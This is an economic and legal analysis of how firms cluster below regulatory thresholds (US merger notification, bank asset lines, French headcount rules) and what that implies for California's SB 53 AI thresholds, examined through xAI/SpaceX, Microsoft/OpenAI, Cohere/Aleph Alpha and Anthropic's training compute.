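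People like round numbers, such as a $50 million price for a company or a workforce of 50, for reasons unrelated to the law. Legislators like them too, so a cluster near a legal threshold may not be caused by the law. The most convincing studies therefore use a threshold that changes from year to year, or a group that the law exempts. If the law is the cause, the cluster should move with the threshold and be absent from the exempt group.

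### Mergers priced just under the notification line

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to a merger above a certain value to notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before closing. The agencies have up to 30 days to review the deal, and if they have concerns they send a Second Request, a demand for much more information. In 2000 Congress raised the main threshold from $15 million to $50 million, and it now changes each year with national income.

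Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the threshold. They measured how far each of 19,886 deals announced between 2001 and early 2020 fell from the threshold then in force. They counted 176 deals in the $2.5 million bin immediately below the threshold and 96 in the bin immediately above. They took the average of each bin's two neighbours as its expected count, which gives 121 and 141, so the lower bin has 45 per cent more deals than expected and the upper one about 30 per cent fewer.

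Averaging the neighbouring bins slightly exaggerates the effect, because the bins just below and just above the threshold are each other's neighbours. The shortage above the threshold lowers the expected number below it, and the excess below raises the expected number above. The published figures imply that the next bins out hold about 146 and 106 deals, and a straight line between those two gives a fairer comparison.

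| Bin | Deals | Expected, average of neighbours | Expected, straight line between outer bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second below | 146 | – | – |
| Just below | 176 | 121 | 133 |
| Just above | 96 | 141 | 119 |
| Second above | 106 | – | – |

The surplus is then 43 deals, or about a third, and the shortage is 23. The effect is still large and falls within the 28 to 45 per cent range of Kepler and colleagues' own estimates.

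The study's checks are its strongest part. The researchers ran the same test at 100 false thresholds, up to 25 per cent above or below the real one, and none produced as sharp a break. Hotel and property deals, which never need notification, show no break, and neither do ordinary deals tested against the following year's threshold, so a preference for round prices can't explain the pattern.

The contracts suggest that owners may accept a lower price in return for other benefits. One is an earnout, a later payment that depends on how the business performs. When a contract includes an earnout, the buyer's board must estimate the fair value of the whole deal, and that estimate determines whether the parties must notify. Among deals within 10 per cent of the threshold, those with an earnout were 6.2 percentage points more likely to be below it. Buyers in deals below the threshold were also more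 likely to pay in cash, to pay to extend the insurance of the seller's directors, to accept a higher deductible before claiming damages, and to give the seller's chief executive a job or a stake afterwards.

This part of the evidence is weaker. The tests on insurance and deductibles rest on 122 and 99 deals, and the finding that private sellers received a lower premium is barely significant at the 10 per cent level. Nobody can observe the price the parties would have agreed without the law. Kepler and colleagues also compare their 55 surplus deals with the 928 Second Requests the agencies made over the period, and conclude that the agencies missed deals equal to nearly 6 per cent of that number. That is an upper bound, because it assumes that all 55 would have drawn a Second Request.

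Fifty-five deals over nineteen years is about three a year. The threshold had a much bigger effect on deals well below it. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that, among deals exempted from notification when Congress raised the threshold, investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to firms responding to weaker scrutiny. Kepler and colleagues cite his estimate of up to 324 additional mergers between competitors a year. These deals were already well below the new threshold, so the firms had no need to lower their prices and a bunching test would not detect them.

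Wollmann uses a difference-in-differences comparison, which sets the change in deals affected by the reform against the change in deals it left alone. The comparison depends on the two groups being otherwise alike, and Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, acknowledges the worry that his sample runs from small deals to mega-mergers. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objects that more mergers between competitors do not by themselves show harm to competition. That matters for antitrust policy, but much less for whether firms react to a threshold, which the objection does not address.

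Small deals can do harm without any gaming, so a regulator who looked only for avoidance would miss some harmful mergers. Wollmann's later research on kidney dialysis found no bunching of deals below the threshold, which he attributed to the legal risk of deliberately avoiding notification. Yet Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exempt dialysis mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and made care worse, and that requiring notice of all of them from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, studied only publicly listed targets, where manipulating the price is unlikely, and still found less research spending and less valuable patents after deals below the threshold.

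### Banks at 10 billion dollars

A bank's total assets are harder to adjust than the price of a deal. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set a $10 billion asset threshold for several rules, including yearly stress tests (which Congress later confined to much larger banks), examination by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and a cap on the fee a bank earns when a customer pays by debit card.

After the Dodd-Frank Act, banks approaching $10 billion in assets slowed their growth, mostly by taking in deposits more slowly. While they stayed below the line, they bought fewer investments and earned a lower return on their assets. They then grew faster as they crossed it, and the extra growth came from acquisitions. Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew found in *Bright Lines* that banks approaching the line were significantly more likely to buy another bank than similar banks had been before the act. They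 also paid more and chose bigger targets.

Banks near the threshold prefer big targets because the cost of crossing it is fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing costs a bank $20 million a year and that each acquired bank adds yearly profit equal to 0.5 per cent of its assets. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets that buys a rival with $1 billion gains $5 million a year and loses $20 million. It breaks even if the rival has $4 billion and comes out ahead only if the rival is larger. A bank that expects to cross eventually therefore has a reason to wait below the threshold until it finds a large enough partner, and to pay extra for it.

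Only the fixed costs of Dodd-Frank, such as the staff and systems for a stress test, give a bank a reason to merge well past the size threshold. The cap on debit card fees costs a bank money on every payment, so the loss grows with the number of customers and a merger doesn't reduce the loss per customer.

The comparison over time is the weak point, because comparing banks before and after the act can't fully separate the law's effect from other changes around 2010, including those in interest rates and the supply of weakened rivals to buy. Marsh and Jacobs, in research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that mergers drove most asset growth at individual banks before the pandemic, which makes it less surprising that a bank would cross a size line by merging. They found that inflation has mattered more since then, so a bank can now move towards a line fixed in dollars without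 choosing to grow.

The lower return on assets is good evidence that the restraint was real, since a bank that only relabelled its assets would have no reason to earn less. *Bank regulatory size thresholds, merger and acquisition behavior, and small business lending* (Bindal, Bouwman and colleagues, 2020) examines lending to small firms as well as mergers. Some banks also stay small to avoid heavier duties under the Community Reinvestment Act, which pushes banks to lend in poorer areas. They reject more loans in those areas, and other banks don't make up the difference. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) cautions that extending the act to new institutions could lead them to do the same.

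Larger banks may also be waiting below higher thresholds. Advisor Perspectives (2025) counted five regional banks within $50 billion of the $250 billion line and another six just below $100 billion, when investors expected regulators to be more receptive to mergers. These counts are weak evidence of waiting, because the bands are wide and nobody knows how many banks would be in them anyway. The International Center for Law & Economics' *How Arbitrary Thresholds Distort Financial Markets* (2026) accepts that thresholds can be useful but objects to regulators using asset size as a proxy for risk without enough evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* argues, by contrast, that a simple criterion keeps the treatment of banks objective and transparent. Both arguments also apply to training-compute thresholds.

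### French firms at 49 employees

In France, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and report monthly on its labour contracts. Collective dismissals also became more expensive. Tax records show a spike in the number of firms with exactly 49 employees and a steep drop at 50. Firms with 49 employees are also more likely to have the same headcount two years running (12 per cent) than firms with 47 (4 per cent).

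*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012) uses this pattern to estimate what the law costs. It draws on tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007, and its main result comes from manufacturers in 2000. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^−β, and this forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. In France β is about 1.8, but the line breaks at 50 employees. The number of firms spikes at 49 employees and then dips until about 58, after which the line resumes with the same slope but lower down.

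A fixed cost of crossing would produce the spike and the valley. A cost that rises with every employee also pushes down the whole line beyond the valley, because regulated firms hire fewer people than they otherwise would. Let T be the height of the lower line as a share of where it would have been without the law. The implied tax on labour then follows from

τ = T^(−(1−θ)/(β−1)),

where τ is one plus the tax rate and θ describes diminishing returns, with output rising in proportion to n^θ. Garicano and colleagues take θ = 0.8 from earlier research and arrive at a tax of 2.3 per cent. Putting that back into the formula gives T of about 0.91, so there are roughly 9 per cent fewer firms at each size above the valley than an unbroken line would predict. If θ is 0.5, the same 9 per cent implies a tax of 5.9 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on a parameter that the size distribution can't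 supply.

The estimated fixed cost is negative, at about 94 per cent of one worker's yearly wage, perhaps because the required record-keeping also helps firms organise their work. At 50 employees the two parts add up to a fifth of one worker's wage, or around 6,700 euros a year. If the model is right, thousands of firms have stayed small to avoid a fairly modest cost.

The best-known estimate for French labour law is a loss of 3.4 per cent of GDP. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3 per cent, almost all of it regulated firms' spending on compliance. Garicano and colleagues count this spending as waste because they find no fall in wages above the threshold, which they would expect if workers valued the new benefits. Firms that fail to grow leave some people working in the wrong firms, but the output lost this way is only 0.02 per cent of GDP. Most of the remaining loss arises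 because French wages adjust by only about 70 per cent of the full adjustment in their model, which leaves about 140,000 people without jobs. The small loss from misplaced workers fits the model of training runs, in which a firm that stops slightly short of its preferred size gives up very little.

All of this assumes that firms declaring 49 employees actually have 49. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) tested that assumption in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. In the tax records, each employer reports its own headcount in an annex to its return. Employers separately file payroll data on every worker for social security, where mistakes can bring heavy fines. When they recalculated each firm's headcount from the payroll data, using the tax form's definition, the spike at 49 disappeared.

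Careless counting can't explain the gap between the two records, because honest mistakes wouldn't keep producing a count of 49. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, show that the share of firms declaring too few workers jumps from about 50 to 70 per cent exactly where the true number reaches 50. Declaring one worker too few becomes much more common at 50 true employees, two too few at 51, three too few at 52, and so on, which keeps the declared number at 49.

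Under-reporting headcount helped French firms avoid works councils. The share of firms that have a works council, or have at least tried to elect one, jumps from around 25 to 60 per cent when the *declared* headcount passes 49. There is practically no jump at 50 true full-time equivalents, the measure in the labour code. This legal headcount is hard to calculate and nobody publishes it, so unions and employees go by the declared figure, which is public. Firms that under-reported also grew about as fast as comparable firms that did not.

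Garicano and colleagues had considered whether firms were under-reporting their staff, and thought this couldn't explain much. They pointed to heavy fines and to 2,190 state inspectors, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees. They also noted that investment per worker rises just below 50 employees, as it would if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. But under-reporting could also produce this rise, since a firm with 53 employees that declares 49 appears to invest 8 per cent more per worker without buying anything. Their better defence is that payroll data gave similar results, because the estimated tax depends mainly on the lower line beyond the valley and not on the spike. However, the payroll data look fairly smooth around 50, and the works council evidence is hard to explain if most firms were obeying the law. The 3.4 per cent estimate is probably too high,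 and much of the spike comes from firms under-reporting their staff.

A researcher needs two records of the same quantity, including one that the firm can't easily change, to tell real restraint from misreporting. It also helps to know which record enforcers use and whether the firms bunched just below the threshold later grow more slowly than others.

Firms could also stay below 50 employees by splitting into subsidiaries. Garicano and colleagues found the break among stand-alone firms too, so splitting can't fully explain it. When they counted each group's subsidiaries as one firm, the break became less pronounced, which could mean that some groups had split.

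### What this implies for mergers of AI companies

In the merger and bank studies, some firms structure a deal to stay below a threshold, while others wait and then make a deal large enough to spread the cost of crossing it. Firms could do either at California's revenue threshold.

Most of the full duties cost a developer the same regardless of its revenue. If they cost $10 million a year, they would take about 2 per cent of revenue from a developer with $510 million and 1 per cent from one with $1 billion. By the banks' logic, the merger of A and B, with combined revenue of $580 million, is a poor one if A already has a frontier model. A would do better to buy something small and stay under $500 million, or to find a much bigger partner. But $10 million is small compared with the price of an AI company, so the duties could tip a choice between two similar deals but are unlikely to cause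 one.

The leap does not work for the compute threshold, because two banks' assets add up and the compute of two separate models does not.

Firms can most easily shape a number when measuring it requires judgement, as the earnouts show. New York's original cost test had the same weakness, because developers assessed their own training costs. Counting FLOP leaves less room for this, though a developer still has to decide which later training is a material modification. The French case points to a simpler danger, that a developer could cross the threshold and not report it. A developer that ran to 1.05 × 10^26 operations and published nothing would look the same from outside as one that stopped at 0.95 × 10^26. Chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud invoices could provide a second record to check against, as payroll data did in France, but only if regulators had access to them.

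### Why a bunching test would fail for AI models

There are too few AI models to detect this kind of avoidance statistically. Suppose that without a law a model near the threshold is equally likely to finish just above or just below it, and that avoidance shifts the odds to 65 to 35, about the split between the two merger bins nearest the line. With ten models near the threshold, a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would need at least nine of them below it. Avoidance would produce that result only about 9 per cent of the time. Detecting the shift four times out of five would take roughly 70 models, all close to the threshold. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027, but most of them will be far above it.

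Compute also grows in larger steps than headcount. A French firm can add one employee at a time, but a developer's next flagship model may take four or five times the compute of the last one. If each flagship takes 4.5 times as much compute as the one before, a developer passing the threshold has about a 13 per cent chance of training one within 10 per cent of it. A gap around 10^26 could therefore appear even if no developer were avoiding the threshold.

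Developers also keep most training figures private, so researchers would have to use estimates. Garicano and colleagues simulated the French distribution of firm sizes with different amounts of random error in the headcounts. The spike was plain with a typical error of about 16 per cent, but almost invisible with errors of around 65 per cent. An outsider's estimate of a training run could easily be that far off.

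The checks that made the merger study convincing aren't available either. The merger notification threshold moves every year, while the 10^26 compute threshold is fixed and is a round number that engineers might choose as a target anyway. If a legislature raises the compute threshold, researchers could do what Wollmann did and compare the models that the change exempts with those whose status stays the same.

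*Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models the French rules as a one-time cost, which a firm pays when it first reaches 50 employees, plus a payroll tax for as long as it stays there. Garicano and colleagues doubt the one-time part, because firms that had been above 50 in the past still clustered at 49 employees. California's rule is closer to a one-time cost, since a frontier developer's status appears to last. Any restraint would have to come before a developer first crosses the threshold, which happens only once, and there may be nothing to measure afterwards. The evidence would have to come from the developer's own plans and from what it changed once it knew where the threshold would be.

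## Real combinations of AI companies: xAI with X and SpaceX, and Microsoft with OpenAI

There are too few AI models for a statistical test, so the evidence on avoidance has to come from individual deals. The largest merger so far involving a developer above the compute threshold is evidence against avoidance. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had crossed that threshold with Grok 3 by February 2025. Within twelve months, xAI had bought the social network X, and the rocket company SpaceX had bought xAI. A developer trying to keep its revenue under 500 million dollars would not have combined with two companies that earn billions.

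### What X and SpaceX added

xAI acquired X Holdings, the parent of the former Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's prospectus, as reported in Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. Outsiders knew little about xAI's finances until SpaceX filed in May 2026 to sell shares to the public. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) gives audited revenue for the whole group, and *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) gives the part that came from X and xAI together in 2024 and 2025. The 2023 split below is an estimate, which subtracts the revenue of the satellite and launch businesses from the total.

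| Calendar year | X and xAI | Rockets and satellites | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $3.0 billion | about $7.4 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 2024 | $2.6 billion | $11.4 billion | $14.0 billion |
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $15.5 billion | $18.7 billion |

The table shows 2023 revenue for a group formed in 2026 because SpaceX restated its past accounts as if it had always owned X and xAI. Development Corporate's *The Common Control Troika* explains that SpaceX did this by treating both mergers as deals between companies under common control. American accounting rules allow this treatment only for companies that the same owner controlled before and after the deal. SpaceX's accounts therefore imply that Musk already controlled all three companies when they were separate.

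That matters because California's SB 53 counts the revenue of any company "under common control with" the developer. X and SpaceX were xAI's affiliates before either merger, so neither merger added a dollar to the revenue that counts. When the law took effect on 1 January 2026, SpaceX had not yet bought xAI, but the group's 2025 revenue of 18.7 billion dollars already counted, at about 37 times the threshold. xAI had also trained Grok 3 by then, so it owed the full duties from the law's first day. (Maldonado gives no total for the Grok 3 run. The law doesn't need one, because any amount above 10^26 has the same effect.)

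The result would have been the same if the law had existed earlier. In February 2025, the revenue test would have applied to 2024, when X and xAI took in $2.6 billion and SpaceX another $11.4 billion. X's revenue alone had been several times the threshold since 2023, when Musk founded xAI, so training compute was the only test xAI had yet to meet. The look-back dispute over the merger of A and B doesn't arise here, because common control began before the years that count.

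The mergers did make the result easier to check. While the three companies were private and separate, a regulator who wanted to add up their revenue would have had to ask each for its accounts and then show that Musk controlled them all. One public, audited figure now covers all three. Selling shares to the public barely reduced Musk's control. Before the sale, he held 12.2 per cent of the class of shares SpaceX was selling and 93.3 per cent of a second class that carries far more votes. Together, these gave him 84.3 per cent of the votes, and SpaceX expected him to keep about 83.6 per cent afterwards.

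Musk also runs the carmaker Tesla, whose 2025 sales were five times SpaceX's, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). He owns a minority of Tesla's shares, so it is arguable whether he controls the company as the law defines control. The answer makes no difference to xAI because SpaceX and X are already counted.

None of the reported motives for the mergers concerns AI law. xAI bought X six months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. SpaceX told investors that combining its rockets and satellites with xAI's models would allow it to put large amounts of computing power into orbit. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) instead attributes the merger to xAI's need for a richer owner, since it had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue.

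### Whether xAI would have crossed alone

If xAI had belonged to someone with no other companies, its own revenue would probably have put it below 500 million dollars in 2025 and far above that in 2026.

SpaceX doesn't publish xAI's revenue separately. Its IPO filing gives no figure for Grok subscriptions or for developers' payments to use xAI's models, according to the newsletter The Innovation Attorney. An estimate has to start from the 3.2 billion dollars that X and xAI earned together. Excluding X's advertising, the two brought in about 6.7 per cent of the group's 2025 revenue, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. That is about 1.25 billion dollars, and it still includes X subscriptions and sales of X's data.

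The growth between 2024 and 2025 narrows the estimate further. Revenue other than advertising rose by 465 million dollars, of which 365 million came from X and Grok subscriptions and 88 million from data licensing, leaving about 12 million for everything else. If xAI had earned nothing in 2024 and X's own subscriptions had not grown, xAI's 2025 revenue would be 365 + 12 = 377 million dollars. That is under the threshold, even with every new subscription credited to Grok. The estimate could still be too low, because Grok earned something in 2024 and may have replaced some older X subscriptions. xAI may also have sold services to Musk's other companies, which would cancel out in group accounts. But xAI would need another 123 million dollars from these sources to pass the threshold.

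In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity at xAI's data centres in Memphis for 1.25 billion dollars a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. At the full fee, the contract brings in 500 million dollars every twelve days. A stand-alone xAI that owned the same data centres and signed the same contract would have passed the 500 million dollar threshold during 2026 and become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027.

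Common ownership brought the full duties forward by about a year. During that year, a stand-alone xAI would have owed only the basic duties, although the AI business spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and lost $6.4 billion. The revenue test is supposed to identify developers that can afford heavy duties, but without its owner's other companies, it would have missed one of the biggest spenders in the industry. A contract to rent out chips would then have put xAI over the revenue limit, even though the contract has nothing to do with its models, because SB 53 counts that income like any other revenue.

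### Microsoft's 27 per cent of OpenAI

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, supplied much of its computing power and licensed its technology. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft disclosed that it would hold about 27 per cent of the new company on an as-converted diluted basis, which counts convertible investments and promised shares as ordinary shares. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) explains why competition authorities that looked at the relationship found no merger they could review.

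Merger authorities assess whether one company has gained enough power over another's strategic decisions to control it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) distinguishes material influence, which lets a company affect another's policy, from de facto control, which lets it decide that policy in practice. A move from influence to control can count as a new merger. The CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy through its investment, its informal access to OpenAI's governance, its role as exclusive supplier of computing power and its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. It concluded that these together did not amount to de facto control.

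The CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. OpenAI had found new investors and a bank credit line. It had also renegotiated its computing contract, so that Microsoft was no longer the exclusive provider and kept only the right to be offered new work first. OpenAI could then build data centres with other partners, including SoftBank and Oracle. Microsoft later gave up its right to the first offer in the October 2025 restructuring. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also decided that merger control did not apply.

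Vaithyanathan is sceptical of this outcome. She argues that OpenAI never became independent of Microsoft, and that two years of renegotiation changed the form of that dependence to a disclosed stake and a different set of contracts, each time short of control. Her argument is stronger on competition than on control. Microsoft's influence is obviously large, but it is not directing OpenAI's decisions if it can't stop OpenAI from signing with rival suppliers.

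SB 53 uses the same idea of control to decide which companies are affiliates, but sets no percentage. A California court would not be bound by the CMA's conclusion, and might borrow from American securities rules, which define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or other means. Under that definition, Microsoft's 27 per cent stake could give it control if it came with the right to appoint most of OpenAI's board. A non-profit foundation kept that right after the restructuring, so Microsoft is very probably not an affiliate, in which case its revenue does not count towards OpenAI's.

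OpenAI's own sales are far above 500 million dollars, so the answer changes nothing for OpenAI. It could matter a great deal for a smaller developer with a rich backer. For example, suppose a developer has trained a frontier model and earns 200 million dollars a year, and its investor earns 100 billion. If the investor holds 27 per cent and has no other power, the developer's revenue for the test is 200 million dollars, and it owes only the basic duties. If the investor raises its stake to 51 per cent of the votes, all of the investor's revenue is added, so the figure becomes 100.2 billion and the developer owes the full duties.

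It makes sense to exclude an investor's revenue when the investor doesn't control the developer. A controlling owner can pay for a safety framework and the staff to run it, and can make the subsidiary comply, while a minority investor can do neither and may not even know what the developer is training. Counting every investor's revenue would also cover ordinary financing. The chipmaker Nvidia holds small stakes in many AI companies, and each of them would count as a large developer because of Nvidia's sales.

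A compromise would be to count an investor's revenue in proportion to its stake, but this would be nearly as broad. Any investor with a 27 per cent stake and revenue above about 1.1 billion dollars would take the hypothetical developer over the threshold, since 27 per cent of 1.1 billion is about the 300 million dollars the developer lacks.

The drawback of leaving out the backer's revenue is that a backer can supply most of what makes a developer strong without controlling it. Large technology companies often invest by providing computing power, which is what the other threshold measures. A start-up could train a model of several times 10^26 operations on a partner's chips and still report modest revenue. A test based on the developer's own spending on compute would then describe its resources better than counting more companies as its affiliates.

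Vaithyanathan notes that advisory firms increasingly treat the structure of a deal as a way to manage the risk of merger review. Like the earnouts in deals priced just under the American notification threshold, this is evidence of planning around a legal test, but the test is one of competition law. The record contains no evidence that Microsoft or OpenAI chose a minority stake with California's affiliate rule in mind. Microsoft made its main investments years before the rule existed.

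### Hiring the staff and licensing the model

In 2024 three large companies each gained most of the benefits of buying an AI developer without buying it. Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, and paid to license its models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, a start-up that built software agents, and Google made one with Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. All three start-ups survived as separate companies with fewer people.

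Authorities disagreed about how to classify the Inflection deal. The CMA decided that hiring key staff and licensing technology amounted to a merger, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, but cleared it because a substantial loss of competition was unlikely. Germany's competition office found that the deal did not meet the national thresholds for review, and the European Union closed its procedure. Brazil's competition authority ordered a review under a provision that lets it examine deals below the revenue levels at which companies must notify, reasoning that the deal had the economic substance of a conventional acquisition. In 2026 the same authority decided that Google's deal with Character.AI fell outside merger law.

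The start-ups gave commercial reasons for these deals. Adept said that if it had kept building its own models, raising money would have taken much of its attention. Character.AI said that other companies now offered better models, which let it concentrate on its product, and Inflection turned to selling its technology to businesses. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, partly to learn whether firms were using them to avoid merger review. In their January 2025 report, as the OECD summarises it, they raised concerns about access to computing power and talent, the cost of switching suppliers, and cloud companies' access to sensitive information.

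AI safety laws probably did not motivate any of the three deals. No American state had a frontier model law in force in 2024. If Grok 3 was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, none of these start-ups had trained a model that large, so even a law like SB 53 would have imposed no duties on them.

The form would nevertheless be useful to a company that did want to avoid SB 53. Suppose a start-up with 100 million dollars of revenue has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a retailer with 50 billion dollars of sales and no AI models of its own wants the technology. The options compare as follows:

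| Deal | Start-up's duties | Retailer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer buys the start-up's shares | Full, because the retailer's revenue now counts | None of its own |
| Retailer hires the staff and licenses the model | Basic | None, unless it trains the model further |

Duties under SB 53 depend on who controls a company and who trained a model, and neither changes when a group of engineers moves to a new employer. The retailer would have the engineers and a working copy of the weights, while the only company with duties would be a shell that earns little and may have nobody left to carry them out. This gap is bigger than the one over closing dates because it doesn't expire after a year, though it would narrow once the retailer fine-tuned the model, as in B's purchase of A's business.

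The same structure would achieve much less for Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Each is far above the revenue threshold, so it owes the full duties as soon as it trains its own frontier model. The structure would suit a large company that wants to use a frontier model but never train one, as is common outside the AI industry. But such a company can usually just pay a developer for access, which costs less than hiring the developer's staff and also brings no duties.

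California could borrow the Brazilian approach and let an official treat a deal as an acquisition when it is one in substance. That would address the retailer's case, but it would also make the law less predictable for developers.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

There appears to have been no completed merger in 2025 or 2026 between two AI developers that were both training large models below California's thresholds. The closest candidate is the merger of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, with Aleph Alpha of Germany.

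Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their alliance on 24 April 2026, and Fortune (2026) presented it as part of a push by middle-sized powers for "sovereign AI" that does not depend on the United States or China. They signed the merger agreement in September, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). By mid-November the merger was "in the final stages of completion", according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026), and there is no later report that it closed.

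The deal is also unequal, with Cohere's shareholders due to receive about 90 per cent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* calls it an acquisition in substance. According to The Logic, Aleph Alpha stopped building foundation models in mid-2024 and now makes software that clients use to build their own applications. Unlike the merger of A and B, the deal therefore doesn't join two training programmes.

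No compute total seems to be public for any model from either company, so there is no evidence that either has passed 10^26 operations. If neither has, the merged firm is in the same position as A and B and has no obligations. That could change. In October 2026 Cohere (2026) announced the first part of a funding round of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, and its finance chief said some of the money would pay for the computing infrastructure "needed to train frontier‑level enterprise models".

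Cohere's revenue happens to be very close to the threshold. The company reportedly reached annual recurring revenue of 240 million US dollars in 2025. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at one moment, whereas the SB 53 threshold is based on what a company actually takes in over a calendar year. Cohere says its annual recurring revenue at the end of September 2026 was 165 per cent higher than a year earlier.

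The reports don't give the month in which the rate reached 240 million, and the result depends on it. If the rate is R at the start of 2026 and grows steadily at 2.65 times a year, revenue for the year is R × (2.65 − 1)/ln 2.65, or about 1.69R. R is 240 million if Cohere reached that rate only at the end of December 2025, and about 306 million if it did so at the end of September and grew for another three months. Aleph Alpha's sales are not in these reports, so the table uses one-ninth of Cohere's revenue, an assumption in line with the split of the shares.

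| | $240 million reached in September 2025 | $240 million reached in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's recurring revenue rate, end of September 2026 | $636 million | $498 million |
| Cohere's estimated revenue in 2026 | $518 million | $406 million |
| Estimate with Aleph Alpha | $576 million | $451 million |

Cohere passes the threshold without Aleph Alpha if the earlier date is right. If the later date is right, the two companies together stay below it. The merger would change the outcome only if Cohere's own 2026 revenue fell between $450 million and $500 million. Even then, if the deal closed in December and a regulator counted Aleph Alpha's sales only from closing, those sales would add almost nothing to the 2026 total. Cohere has bought three other companies this year, and their revenue counts in the same way.

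If Cohere crossed 10^26 operations in 2027, it would therefore owe either the basic or the full duties that year, depending on a few tens of millions of dollars in revenue. By 2028 it would probably owe the full duties, because growth at even half the current pace would take its 2027 revenue well past $500 million.

Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, is the lead investor in Cohere's new funding round. If Schwarz controlled Cohere, its supermarket sales would count towards Cohere's revenue, and the threshold would no longer reflect the size of Cohere's own business. Control looks unlikely, because the round is 7 billion Canadian dollars at a valuation of 35.7 billion, or about a fifth of the company, and several investors are sharing it.

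The German government plans to buy a stake in Cohere for one euro. According to *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere*, a November 2026 report from the dpa-AFX news agency, the stake comes with extensive special rights, and Cohere has to protect jobs, research and investment in Germany. Such rights limit what a company may do without letting the holder run it, so they probably also fall short of control. But they show that power over a developer can be almost unrelated to the money invested, which makes a test based on percentages alone easy to get around. SB 53 avoids that weakness by leaving control undefined, though this creates some uncertainty for developers with unusual investors.

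## Claude models trained below 10^26 operations: efficiency or avoidance

None of the large AI deals of 2025 and 2026 shows a developer arranging its revenue or ownership around an AI law. Training runs are harder to judge, because developers usually keep their compute totals secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had pushed the frontier of capability. If he is right, models that the states' threshold was supposed to cover have fallen below it. Anthropic may train efficiently, or it may have kept its runs small to avoid regulation. The public evidence favours efficiency, but most of it comes from Anthropic.

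### What McCandlish said and what he left out

IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese technology news report, gives a fuller version of McCandlish's argument. He said that outsiders overestimate the compute behind Claude and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs stop growing. He therefore thinks regulators should look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single run.

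Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in an article published the same day. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. Compute would still be perhaps its most important resource, but the developer would use it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Of these, only reinforcement learning applied to the model itself clearly counts toward California's total.

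McCandlish named no models and gave no totals. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that he later said the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, which brings it close to California's method. It's still unclear whether he counted the compute for synthetic data or for a larger teacher model. A Claude model distilled from a larger one could be under 10^26 operations while owing much of its ability to a training run far above that.

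"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, thinks the statement is consistent with the larger Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations, and that the models below the threshold are probably some of the Opus models. He previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for Opus 4. The reduction he now considers, to a quarter of that, would give about 7.5 × 10^25.

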